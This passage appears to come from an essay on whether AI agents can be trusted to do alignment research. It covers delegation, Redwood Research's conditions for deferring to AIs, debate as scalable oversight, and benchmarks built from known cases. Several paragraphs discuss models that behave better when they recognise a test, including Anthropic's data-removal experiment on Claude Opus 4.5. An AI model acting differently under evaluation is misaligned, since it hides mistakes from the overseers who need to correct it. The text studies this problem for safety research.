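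The proofs about the PC algorithm were evidence about a process, while an experiment on one of the arrows it draws tests an output. For agents, evidence about the process comes mainly from studying how their behaviour carries over from one kind of task to another. If people can check physics problems at two levels of difficulty but not at a third, harder level, they can train an agent on the easiest level and test it on the next. If it does well, they have some reason to expect good work at the third level, though someone still has to judge how similar the step from the second level to the third is to the step they tested.

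### When to delegate

Another argument from 2026 is that people who automate alignment research should ask under what conditions they can safely delegate a task, rather than whether they have verified that the model is aligned. Testing a model against a known standard is fairly easy to delegate, but deciding what should count as misalignment is harder to delegate because there is no independent standard for checking the answer.

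Scientists depend on results they have not reproduced, and the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen holds that they can trust one another because researchers are answerable for their work. Nobody can hold an AI system responsible in the same way, so on Koskinen's view people can rely on it only as far as the evidence of its reliability allows. The 2026 reply is that three conditions could substitute for responsibility. The model must be able to apply general principles to cases the principles do not settle, handle unusual cases predictably, and let people find and correct its mistakes.

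Each of these conditions also needs evidence. To show that a model handles unusual cases predictably, someone has to test it on some of them and judge whether the results apply to the rest, so verification remains a problem, though a narrower one. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, tests would also miss the mistakes that people need to correct. Still, asking about conditions can make the decision easier, because a developer can delegate some tasks and keep others.

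*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes more demanding conditions for letting AI systems take over almost all safety work. Redwood wants the systems to do good work on messy questions with little feedback, weigh evidence about as well as leading human experts, and accept correction and shutdown. They would have to keep this up through the equivalent of years or decades of human work. Redwood favours handing over some tasks before others, and using systems only slightly more capable than the task requires, because people can oversee them more easily. It expects behavioural tests to help developers improve these systems but not to provide high assurance, because some tasks are too large or too risky to run even once as a test.

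Redwood Research hopes that the first systems need not be perfect, because they could help make their successors better aligned and wiser. If the 5 per cent chance of error in the earlier example halved with each generation, all ten assessments would be right about 90 per cent of the time, rather than 60. If it doubled, the first five would all be right only about 8 per cent of the time. Redwood is fairly confident that this kind of self-improvement is possible, but not about how good the first system must be. It also warns that a rushed handover would carry enormous risks.

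### Smaller questions, AI reviewers and easier training tasks

Researchers have proposed several ways to improve the judgements themselves. One is to break a hard question into parts that people can check. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and the human judge may have to settle only the one point that decides between the two answers. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise work they could not judge alone.

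Carlsmith doubts that this will always be enough, because a large team of ordinary crowd workers would probably struggle to evaluate new research in string theory, even with the questions broken down and AI systems debating each one. Carlsmith adds that supervising research at the level of top human experts should be much easier than supervising work far beyond it. Bowkis and colleagues also object that some of the smaller questions still require judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a new agent. They add that the answers are hard to combine. A debate over a deductive argument can concentrate on a single false step, since that is enough to refute it, but a safety assessment draws on many uncertain and related pieces of evidence and may have no single step that decides it.

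Another proposal would greatly reduce the amount of evidence people have to read. An agent would periodically carry out a few new studies meant to capture what a large body of research had found. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. The new studies would score well if it succeeded. But because the score rewards agreement with the original research, an error shared by all the original papers could survive in the new ones.

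AI systems can also help review research. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) suggests letting models try many ideas, then having models replicate the most interesting findings many times. This should remove results due to luck, but not those due to a mistaken assumption. Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, both must be wrong about one of the claims. In their tests of the models' written answers, up to 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions of this kind proved that at least 11 per cent were false. The method misses errors that the models make consistently, because those errors produce no contradictions.

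Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, gives the most optimistic account of the overall plan. He argues that people need to build only the alignment MVP, not an aligned superintelligence, and that they will be able to understand its work because it is in their own field. Jacob Pfau, who wrote the May paper with Bowkis, replied beneath Leike's essay that science corrects itself because independent groups make different mistakes, whereas a few closely related models might all make the same one. Leike agreed that this was a concern but expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time. He also thought that most of the small judgements would not matter much, though nobody has measured how many do.

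Experiments can help settle some of these judgements, such as whether a model gets good alignment scores only because it recognises the tests. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic found a set of training data that made the model much more likely to recognise tests, and removed that data. The model then recognised tests less often. If recognition had been the main reason for its good scores, they should have become worse, but the model behaved better. This is useful evidence about one model, though removing the data may also have changed the model in other ways.

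The remaining proposal is to train agents on tasks people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they cannot. For instance, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it would then design new ones well. But if the existing tests do not measure honesty well, the agent will have learned to predict the wrong thing. Nobody can confirm that the skill has carried over without some way to judge the new designs. Leike reports that Anthropic's researchers made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear answers, although they spent much of the year on them. Their best guess was that the tasks they had answers for did not benefit from extended reasoning, so their methods had little to improve.

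### Known cases for research judgement

To test whether any of these methods works, researchers need hard questions whose answers they already know. Bowkis and colleagues propose two sources. One is tasks that experts can judge but novices can't. Novices judge the work with the help of AI, and researchers compare their judgements with the experts'. The other is research that people finished after a model's training data ended. Researchers could give an agent the notes and code from halfway through such a project and compare what it does next with what the original team did. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest asking agents to predict sets of related events, which would test whether they can combine connected evidence. Another of their suggestions is to have one team hide errors in a collection of papers for another team to find.

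Carlsmith had suggested similar tests in 2025. Physicists who do not specialise in string theory could try to reproduce recent results in the field with help from an AI system that had not seen those results. For conceptual research, someone could write philosophical arguments with subtle flaws and test whether AI assistance helps readers find them.

Bowkis and colleagues describe these tests as future research and report no results. The closest evidence comes from simpler tasks. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked people questions about a story they could not read, while two AI systems that could read it argued for different answers. The people answered correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. This is encouraging, but the systems could quote from a story that contained the answer, and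 there is no such text to settle a dispute about what an honesty benchmark shows.

Testing on cases with known answers carries the same risks here as in causal discovery, including hints, convenient selection and memorised answers. Using research finished after a model's training avoids most of the memorisation. Selecting suitable cases is harder, because researchers know the answer to a finished project from later evidence that settled it, and such questions may be easier than the ones on which a safety assessment depends. Tasks that separate experts from novices use questions the experts get right, so they don't address the central worry about alignment, which is that the experts may be wrong too.

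A good collection would therefore include conclusions that experts accepted and later had to withdraw. The success of NOTEARS on simulated data would be an ideal case, since specialists took about three years to trace it to the variances. Testers could give an agent only the original paper and code and see whether it notices the problem. But the explanation is probably in current models' training data. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using older models, whose training data ended earlier. This provides more cases, but the agents tested are less capable.

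The number of cases also matters. An agent that makes a serious error on 5 per cent of such questions would still have about an even chance of getting 13 in a row right. An agent would have to get 59 independent cases right in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below 5 per cent, and 299 to show that it is below 1 per cent. Because alignment is a young field, researchers may struggle to find that many questions whose answers they are sure of.
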